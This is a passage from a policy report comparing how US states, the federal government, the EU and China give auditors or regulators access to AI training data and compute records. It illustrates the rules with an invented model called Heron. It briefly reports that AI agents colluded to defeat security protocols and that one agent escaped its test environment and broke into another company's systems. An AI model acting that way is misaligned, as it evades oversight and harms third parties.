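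The bill leaves much to regulation, which is probably how training data would come into an assessment. An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan of its methods, and the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for all assessments. If an approved plan included sampling the pre-training data, or reconciling declared compute with cloud invoices, a company would find it hard to argue that the work was unnecessary. But no clause guarantees that such a plan would prevail in a dispute.

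An IVO would have mixed incentives to ask for more information. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives the IVO a strong reason not to approve a model on weak evidence. But a licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

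The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would need an IVO a year after the first suitable one got its licence. If the bill became law at the start of 2027 and the first licence followed in October, no company would need an IVO until October 2028, nine months after the Illinois audits start. On this timeline, the compliance audit would begin a year after enactment, at about the same time as the Illinois audits.

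### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California nearly became the first state to require audits. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, quotes him as saying that rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science" and that the bill would have imposed stringent standards on even basic functions, whatever the risk of a particular use. The institute thinks Newsom abandoned that principle in an executive order 18 months later. His demand for evidence is a fair challenge to a mandate on training data in particular, because outside evaluators have seen so little of that data.

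After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice. In 2025 he signed SB 53, the state's current frontier AI law, which doesn't require anyone to check developers' frameworks. On September 9, 2026, he signed two laws about the people who might do the checking.

The first, SB 813, lets a state body, the Government Operations Agency, designate IVOs. These share a name with the assessors in the federal bill but have far less power. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law doesn't require any company to hire an IVO or be audited. It also has no access clause, so the company and the auditor would settle access in their contract. An IVO's annual report to the state would describe the IVO's methods, funding and governance, but need not include its findings about any company. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary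 flexible framework".

Companies may still want an audit because it could help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, it is relevant, though not conclusive, that the system went through an audit under a standard identified by the agency. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, this suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The benefit doesn't expressly depend on how much the auditor saw. The agency could fix that by choosing standards that require access to training records, but it must first consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, who may share an interest in limiting access.

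The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses controls needed for compliance with state law. An auditor who examined a San Francisco company's framework for the Illinois audit would probably need to register, because SB 53 requires that company to have and follow a framework.

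AB 1405 gives the auditor no right to see anything, but it regulates the audit report. According to Mondaq's summary, the report must include the audit's scope, its results with supporting documentation, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and the audit's limitations. An honest auditor who was refused training logs would have to list that as a limitation. However, the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't appear to require anyone to publish it.

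Newsom then signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18. Its recitals cite apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and cases in which AI agents worked together to defeat security protocols. The order moved up the deadlines in both laws. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the IVO criteria are now due May 1, 2027, instead of January 2028 as SB 813 had required, and the main work on the registry is due December 1, 2027.

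The order also asked experts whether the state should go further. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, including an emergency shutdown mechanism. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026) described the proposal most relevant to access, which would place an IVO inside each frontier company to carry out regular audits and evaluations.

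The experts' recommendations came out on November 18. They call for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Verification during training would be a large change. An auditor present from the start could take a fingerprint of the data before the run and collect compute logs as the chips produced them. The recommendations would take effect only if the Legislature enacted them.

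### New York

New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, has no audit requirement either. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *S. 10373* (New York State Senate, 2026) to add one. The bill will lapse unless it passes by the end of the year, when the Legislature's two-year term ends.

The verifier's task would be wider than in the federal compliance audit. The verifier would check whether the company followed its framework and also point out where the framework is too vague to assess compliance. This would partly solve the problem of companies passing audits by promising little. The verifier would also judge whether the company's redactions were lawful, and whether its statements to the public or to officials about catastrophic risk are inconsistent with the findings. As in Illinois, a public claim about filtered training data would give the verifier a reason to ask for evidence.

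The verifier could see everything the company had submitted to the state office that administers the law, the unredacted versions of what it had published, and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. Unlike the other bills, this one would require the office to write regulations, by July 1, 2028, setting the level of access that companies must provide. The office could include or omit training data and compute records, and would have to review the regulations every year.

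The New York bill would require the office to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity through its regulations, but it doesn't list restrictions that a company may impose. After the law takes effect and before the office adopts those rules, the parties would presumably negotiate their own restrictions. The verifier, rather than the company, would publish a summary within 60 days, and the office or the attorney general could inspect the full report on request. A company that refused access would face the same maximum penalties as in Illinois, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties would apply to any breach of the verification section, so the attorney general wouldn't need the indirect argument that the Illinois Act seems to require.

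### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to the wording published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

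The controls are supposed to operate during training as well as deployment, so an auditor could ask how the company monitored a model during training. The auditor might see the results of tests on checkpoints or the alerts that staff received. These are records of the company's process, and checking that the monitoring works doesn't obviously require a list of the training data or a count of the computing operations.

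Neither the accord's auditor clause nor the later White House statement on dates mentions auditors' access. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also has no common auditor or single testing method. The auditors report to the board committee, and the accord does not promise that the public or the government will see their findings.

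At their December 3 meeting with the administration, the companies agreed to announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, when the auditors are also due, and to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors will thus arrive up to a month before the companies must have standards to check against. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House also described the job differently this time. According to CNA, the auditor is to "monitor model safety", which could be read to include testing the models themselves, while the accord refers only to checking the company's controls.

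The administration wants to keep such oversight voluntary. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. According to NDTV Profit, he described the September accord as "morally binding" and called for "tremendous self-regulation". The accord itself, however, states that codifying these steps in law may make sense over time.

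Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both pushed for government guardrails, and their companies signed the accord, including that sentence. So the two companies and the administration now agree on outside auditors and differ mainly over whether to make audits compulsory. The accord doesn't commit any of them to a position on how much an auditor should see.

### Independence and pay

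A right to information is of little use to an auditor who would lose the client by using it. All of these texts let the developer choose its auditor, though the federal bill and the New York bill would eventually limit the choice to licensed or accredited auditors. Most also let the developer pay the auditor. Illinois, the federal compliance audit, California's SB 813 and the New York bill all forbid making the fee depend on the result. This stops a company from paying a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a less demanding auditor the next year.

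The rules on conflicts of interest vary more. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, is a useful test case for these rules because it has a sales partnership with Anthropic.

- In Illinois, neither party may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define the phrase, which certainly covers shares but may not cover a sales partnership. The federal compliance audit has the same rule.
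- A federal IVO would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry as a whole and report its sources of funding. A firm that earns money by promoting AI products would struggle to do that.
- California's AB 1405 bars an auditor with any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. This is the clearest obstacle for Accenture, if the work counted as a covered audit.
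- The New York bill would ban a financial stake in either direction and let the state add further rules when it accredits verifiers.

AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work, which would have ruled out much of what Arthur Andersen did for Enron. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes earlier versions of the bill, which barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans seeking or accepting such a job only while the auditor is taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the company as soon as that work ends. The New York bill would let the state impose a waiting period, and the federal bill leaves the movement of staff between auditors and developers to regulation.

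The argument for letting auditors take jobs at companies they have audited is that few people are qualified to do the work. But an auditor who hopes to be hired has a reason not to press for material the company would rather withhold, and when a clause entitles the auditor only to what is "reasonably necessary", the auditor has to press to get that material.

### The texts side by side

| Text | What the auditor checks | What the auditor may see | What the developer may restrict | Who reads the report | Maximum penalty |
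|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act (audits from 2028) | Compliance with section 10, including public statements about risk | All materials reasonably necessary | Notes, copies, removal, place of reading | State and public, redacted | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act bill, compliance audit | Compliance with the company's framework | Materials, records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | As in Illinois | Officials and public, redacted, though one clause gives the Under Secretary the full text | $1 million per violation per day |
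| FRONTIER Act bill, IVO assessment | Adequacy of safeguards | The same, unredacted and on request | Only what narrowly protects trade secrets and business information | Government in full, public redacted | $1 million per violation per day |
| New York S. 10373 (bill) | Compliance, vagueness of the framework, redactions, public statements | State filings, unredacted documents, other materials reasonably necessary | Left to regulations | Officials in full on request, public in summary | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
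| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Controls needed for compliance with state law | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the contract allows | The company | For the auditor, removal from the registry and referral to enforcement authorities |
| White House accord | Whether controls work as intended | Not specified | Not specified | The company's board committee | None |

None of the access clauses in the table mentions training data or compute records. The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act bill refer to a model's training data and computing power only to determine which models and companies they cover. SB 813 and the New York bill mention neither, and the accord refers to training only as a period when controls should operate. California's AB 2013, a statute, does mention training data, but it requires a public summary and gives auditors no role.

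An auditor who wants training data or compute records therefore has to infer a right to them from the purpose of the audit. The inference is strongest when an IVO is judging whether a data filter is an adequate safeguard, or when any auditor is checking a specific promise or public claim. It is weakest when the company has promised nothing about its training.

Officials could remove the doubt about auditors' access by regulation under the federal bill or the New York one. The Illinois agency has no power to write rules on access, but it must publish an annual report that may recommend changes to the Act. The first report is due on January 1, 2029, a year after the audits begin, so the first answers will probably come from the contracts that developers and auditors sign in 2027.

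## Regulators' powers to demand training information in the EU and China

Under the American texts, a private auditor has to persuade the company that hired it to share training data and compute records. In the EU and China, developers must give such information to a public authority. Outside experts see the information only if the authority brings them in or the developer has agreed to work with them.

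### What EU developers must document

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to draw up technical documentation for it and keep it up to date. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation. Companies that build products on the model get a separate description of its capabilities and limits, and the public gets only a summary of its training content.

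Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The table below applies these requirements to Heron, the invented model, using the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*.

| Subject | What the company must document | Heron's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Architecture and number of parameters | 667 billion parameters |
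| Training method | Techniques, key design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for | Pre-training, then reinforcement learning on 50,000 tasks |
| Data | Type and origin, how the company obtained, selected and filtered it, number of data points, checks for unsuitable sources and bias | 20 billion documents of five kinds, and a description of the biology filter |
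| Compute | Operations used, training time, other relevant details | 1.35 × 10^26 operations on the Commission's count, 26.5 days of pre-training |
| Energy | Known or estimated consumption | About 89 gigawatt-hours for pre-training |

This list explicitly includes training data and compute, which none of the American access clauses mention by name. The company must also record this information, so it can't answer a request by saying that no record exists.

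How much an official learns still depends on how the company interprets the list in Annex XI, which requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Heron's developer might comply by describing the origin of its 42 public datasets in either one sentence or 42 rows, but only the rows would expose the pirated books. The developer must also describe its biology filter but doesn't have to report how many dangerous papers the filter misses.

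The energy entry is of limited use as a check on compute because a company that doesn't know its energy consumption may estimate it from the compute. If Heron's developer had halved its compute figure, its energy estimate would also fall by half, and the two numbers would still agree. An official would need meter readings or electricity bills to find the error.

Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. For models on the market before August 2, 2025, developers generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter.

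### From dialogue to a formal request

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says it has held them with developers since 2025. If they are not enough, it uses its formal powers, which took effect on August 2, 2026.

The first of those powers is the request for information under *Article 91*, which lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act already requires a company to prepare, plus "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The Commission therefore doesn't have to show that it needs a description of the training data or a compute total, but it does have to justify asking for the underlying records, such as Heron's manifest, a sample of the text or the job logs.

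That justification could be hard to give. The Act's confidentiality article, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers, and requires them to delete it afterwards. An official could probably meet that test for 10,000 documents from a dataset with a suspicious origin. A copy of all 80 terabytes seems unlikely to be strictly necessary when the company could run the official's searches itself.

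The European Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer and share it with the panel, as far as the panel's work requires and with regard for trade secrets. A panel member could therefore read a company's account of its training data without a contract with the company.

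### Evaluation, corrective measures and fines

If a company's answers to a request are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, contains the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and a way to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. This access may be as broad as the access the company gives its own employees.

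The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. This would keep test questions away from a developer that might otherwise train on them.

The regulation's list of what evaluators may see doesn't include training data. The list isn't exhaustive, and access equal to an employee's could well include the data. But Article 92 grants access to "the general-purpose AI model", and a company could argue that this doesn't cover the text the model was trained on. The Commission would have a stronger legal basis if it requested the data under Article 91 and gave it to the evaluators along with the model.

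Access to staff is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI company employees during investigations. According to Mondaq, that power applies to inspections of AI systems, meaning products, and is not part of the rules on models. The AI Office does supervise systems that a company builds on its own model, presumably including ChatGPT, so officials might be able to interview its engineers that way.

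After an evaluation, the Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93, it can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. If the company offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He says the maximum is 1% for companies that refuse information, but Article 101 sets the same limit for breaking the Act, ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer and blocking an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send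 the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These penalties make refusal far more expensive than in Illinois, where the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. Refusing access is also an offence in itself under these rules, while the Illinois Act is ambiguous on this point.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

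The AI Act makes developers of models with systemic risk test them, but doesn't make them hire outsiders to do it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and other companies have to show this some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, according to Christoph, who in May 2026 described Meta as the most prominent holdout.

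Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company has qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk in addition to its own tests. It can skip the independent tests if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to find any, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

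Under the Code, testers' access can include the model's activations, gradients and raw outputs, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, depending on the risk and the method. Testers should also get information such as the system prompt, past test results and "relevant training data". The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, five times as long as SecureBio got with OpenAI's Astra.

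The Code therefore gives an outside evaluator a narrow textual basis for asking about training data. An evaluator who tests whether Heron can help someone make a virus could ask for the virology papers that passed the filter, but probably not for the list of licensed newspapers. The developer first decides what is relevant, and the evaluator has no right to enforce a request. An evaluator who disagreed could tell the AI Office, which could then send its own request.

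A company that signs the Code also sends the AI Office a report on each such model, with the external evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. For independent research after a model's release, the Code generally lets the company delay publication by at most 30 business days. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed. In October they reportedly sought strict editorial control over embedded evaluators, which would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of that limit, even if its wording doesn't cover evaluators on a private contract.

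### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its author, Andreas Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published it in December. Mondaq gives August 29, which must be too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman's confirmation on August 26. The mistake may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, on the weekend of August 29.

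Developers of the most advanced models received one set of questions, which covered how they protect a model from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give external evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A second set went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal dialogues. These companies were asked for the summary and an explanation of how they comply with copyright law.

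Sources disagree about how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq and Nemko Digital say that more than 30 received the copyright questions, while The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports more than 30 as the total. Virkkunen later said in an interview, reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, that about 10 companies got the safety questions and about 20 the copyright ones. Her figures add up to about 30, so "more than 30" is probably the total.

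Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but warns that they were less simple than that. "Simple" has a technical meaning elsewhere in EU law. When the Commission sends a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to a model, the company has no duty to reply, but it can be fined if it gives misleading answers. Similarly, the Commission questioned Microsoft about Bing's AI features in March 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) calls its follow-up in May a legally binding request.

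Article 91 has no such optional version. The developer of a model "shall supply the information requested" and can be fined for failing to do so. A company that ignored one of the August letters because of its title would be taking a serious risk. It might be able to argue in court that the title misled it, but the text of the Act favours the Commission.

The Star describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Virkkunen said some developers received none because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them, so cooperation seems to have spared them these requests. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how external evaluation should work, according to TVN24.

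Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that in October Virkkunen confirmed OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients of the letters. The Commission appears not to have opened formal proceedings or fined anyone by early December. The most visible change is in the number of public summaries, which roughly doubled between August and December by the AI Accountability Lab's count, although the prospect of new fines may have contributed as much as the letters. None of the published accounts mentions a question about training compute.

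### China's inspection duty

Companies that provide generative AI services in China have had a duty to explain their training data to inspectors since August 15, 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with six other agencies. Under Article 19, a company under inspection must explain, as the authorities require, the source, scale and type of its training data, the rules used to label the data, and how its algorithms work. It must also give the inspectors the technical and data support they need.

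Article 19 sets no threshold of size or computing power and no test of necessity. On paper, that gives inspectors more discretion than the AI Office has. But the Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they exclude models that a company uses only internally. The article also does not mention training compute. Inspectors and the institutions that help them must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. For a breach that other laws don't cover, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and, if a company refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service.

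China later added numerical tests for training data, the addition that matters most for auditors. A February 2024 technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee called for companies to manually check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from their training data, at least 96% of which had to be acceptable. Companies also had to use software to check another random sample of at least 10% of the data, with a pass rate of at least 98%. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. A company can run these tests itself or hire an outside assessor, and it submits the results when it registers its service with the authorities.

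China therefore has a published pass mark for training data, which the EU and the United States lack. It covers common faults, mostly political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights. Heron could pass with 160 unacceptable documents among the 4,000 sampled. The sample would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of including any of the 2,000 virology papers. The software check would probably scan about 200 of those papers, but it would flag them only if somebody had set it to look for dangerous biology.

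### Regulators compared with private auditors

A regulator's main advantage over a private auditor is authority. A private auditor who can't see the training data can qualify the report or resign, and the company can look for a less demanding one. A company can't replace the EU's AI Office, which can fine it or take its model off the market. Before the AI Office had those powers, it spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company agreed to share in June 2026, according to The Next Web. Private auditors in the United States still depend on companies' agreement in roughly the same way.

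A regulator with the power to demand information may still not know what to ask for. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained this summer that an AI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into another company's systems, and that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". An auditor inside the company might have heard about it the same day. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which should help, and it can also learn from external evaluators' reports.

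The European system's weakest point is its lack of expertise. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect, according to Agence Europe. Fortune reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff on general-purpose models alone by 2030, and adds that the pool of outsiders qualified to evaluate the most advanced models is even smaller.

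The Commission's conflict rules may shrink that pool further. When it appoints an expert, it has to consider any contract the expert has had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture's work for Anthropic would count against it, and so might the agreements that give a nonprofit such as METR early access to models. The Commission has to weigh these ties, but it can still appoint a conflicted expert if nobody else knows enough.

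The comparison is closer on secrecy. A regulator doesn't build rival models, but its files hold every developer's secrets, which makes them a more valuable target for thieves than any single audit. If the Commission moves to fine a company, the company can see the evidence, which might include a competitor's confidential documents. Only named outside lawyers and technical experts may read those in full, and the Commission can withhold the most sensitive ones. The public learns less than it would from an Illinois audit, because the Illinois Act makes the developer publish a redacted report, while the AI Act has no equivalent for the answers to an Article 91 request.

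Regulators don't depend on developers' fees, which is a clear improvement on having companies pay their own auditors, but they have other interests. In the interview that TVN24 reported, Virkkunen said that Europe's most important task was to speed up the creation of its own models so that it doesn't depend on American and Chinese ones. France and Germany have pressed for a higher compute threshold to spare local companies. In China, the state that inspects the training data also decides which political content it may contain. Washington can also push back. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after Brussels fined Google in July under a different law, so a Commission official deciding whether to demand an American company's training data may have to consider the risk of a trade war.

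## Trade secrets and compelled speech: the case against disclosure

In the United States, a company can challenge a demand for training information as unconstitutional. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has taken that argument to a federal appeals court.

Suppose Heron's developer spent months running experiments to find out which publishers' archives improve the model, then licensed the archives of 12 publishers. The list is valuable because rivals lack it. If a law forces the developer to publish it, a rival can approach the same publishers and skip the experiments. A court that later struck down the law couldn't undo the damage, because rivals would already know the list. The objection also relies on three constitutional rules. The state may not take private property, which can include trade secrets, without paying for it. It also may not force a company to speak or punish one under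 a rule too unclear to follow.

Only the property rule depends on the list being valuable. A company could invoke the other two over a list that no rival wanted.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 and its twelve-item public summary of training data took effect. In the complaint, xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it posted a short description of its data that, in its view, gave away no secrets. On January 16 it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI until the case ended. To get one, a company has to show, among other things, that it will probably win.

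xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) uses legal data to explain why sources matter. Many developers might train on the websites of federal and state courts. One that also used less obvious sources, or assembled a collection of legal briefs, could have a better legal model. xAI claimed the same kind of value for the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. It also described how it keeps them secret: employees sign confidentiality agreements, and each can open only the datasets a current project requires.

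Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found that xAI could sue because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he also found that, on the evidence so far, xAI had not shown that it was likely to win on any of its three claims.

The takings claim failed because it was too general. xAI had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap, but hadn't alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but the owner has to describe it precisely enough to distinguish it from what everybody in the field knows. xAI may be able to add the missing details later, since courts let companies file sensitive information under seal.

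The outcome of the speech claim depended on which level of scrutiny applied to the law. Laws that dictate what somebody must say usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The state usually loses under that test. Commercial speech gets less protection, and under the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The test from *Zauderer* (1985) is easier for the state to meet and covers some disclosures of purely factual and uncontroversial information.

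xAI wanted strict scrutiny. It argued that California was dictating the content of its speech, and that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence systems favoured some developers over others. It also thought the state was trying to influence Grok's answers by exposing "biased" data. The judge found nothing in the statute to support this last point, and noted that the phrase xAI quoted about biased data came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning at length. He considered the disclosures commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. A customer might, for instance, want to know whether a model trained on medical data before relying on its medical answers.

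Bernal therefore applied the intermediate test. xAI had argued that only competitors, not ordinary customers, can use facts about datasets. He replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he left open whether the law requires more disclosure than it needs to, and found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, short of the likelihood it had to show.

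xAI argued that AB 2013 is vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", its list of items isn't exhaustive, and nobody could tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages. The judge noted that xAI had used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint, and he thought the list gave enough guidance. He was less sure about the statute's use of both "training" and "development", and said the question would need evidence about how the industry uses those words. The choice of word determines whether the summary covers the 10 trillion tokens that Heron's developer collected and then discarded.

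The judge refused an emergency order but did not uphold the law, a distinction the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator*. xAI can still win on any of the three claims with more evidence, but AB 2013 applies to it in the meantime.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, on March 17. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied on July 15 that the law serves an important interest in transparency.

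Several organisations filed briefs supporting California on July 22. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, and 28 scholars and civil society groups compared the summary to an ingredient label, arguing that the summary identifies the kinds of data that went into a model without disclosing the datasets, algorithms or source code. They urged the court to use the lenient *Zauderer* test. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which often defends speakers against the government, also argued for a relaxed standard.

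The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of a model for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency, outsiders can't tell whether a company has removed it. But AB 2013 doesn't specifically require disclosures about dangerous material, so the argument better supports a law that lets an auditor test a company's data filter.

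Nine days before the hearing, a different panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's climate disclosure laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the judges divided 2–1 and treated three kinds of disclosure differently:

- A large company probably has to report its own emissions, and those from the energy it buys, because these are facts about its operations.
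- It probably doesn't have to report the emissions of its suppliers and customers, because they are too remote from its own business.
- It probably doesn't have to publish its financial risks from climate change, because that requires subjective predictions.

If the same reasoning applied to AI, a state could most easily require a developer to publish its training compute and a list of its data sources. The state would have a weaker case for making the developer describe the data behind another company's model that had generated some of the developer's synthetic text. A requirement to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk would be the most vulnerable, since such an assessment consists largely of predictions. The ruling may therefore put the safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois already require at greater risk than rules on disclosing compute and data sources. It doesn't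 bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits, but companies there would certainly cite it.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's case on November 18. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited the climate decision and an earlier one on drug prices. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that they had not published a decision by November 28. Their ruling will concern the injunction, so the case can return to Judge Bernal whichever side wins.

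The Supreme Court could still change the rules for everyone. Bernal relied heavily on *Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers explain their prices. The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, and on June 22 the justices asked the federal government whether they should. xAI urged them to take the case in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), arguing that the Ninth Circuit's approach would let states demand almost any fact about a product, including Coca-Cola's formula. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes the opposite danger, that if courts apply strict scrutiny to AB 2013 and strike it down, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, whether or not it concerns AI.

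### When disclosure takes property

The Supreme Court's main decision on trade secrets as property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to sell its pesticides. It objected when Congress allowed the agency to publish much of the data and use it when judging competitors' products. The Court considered the economic effect on the owner, whether the government had upset expectations the owner had reasonably relied on when investing, and the character of the government's action. It decided the case on Monsanto's expectations, which depended on when the company had submitted the data.

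| Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No specific protection | No |
| From October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Limited protection, under rules that Monsanto knew | No |

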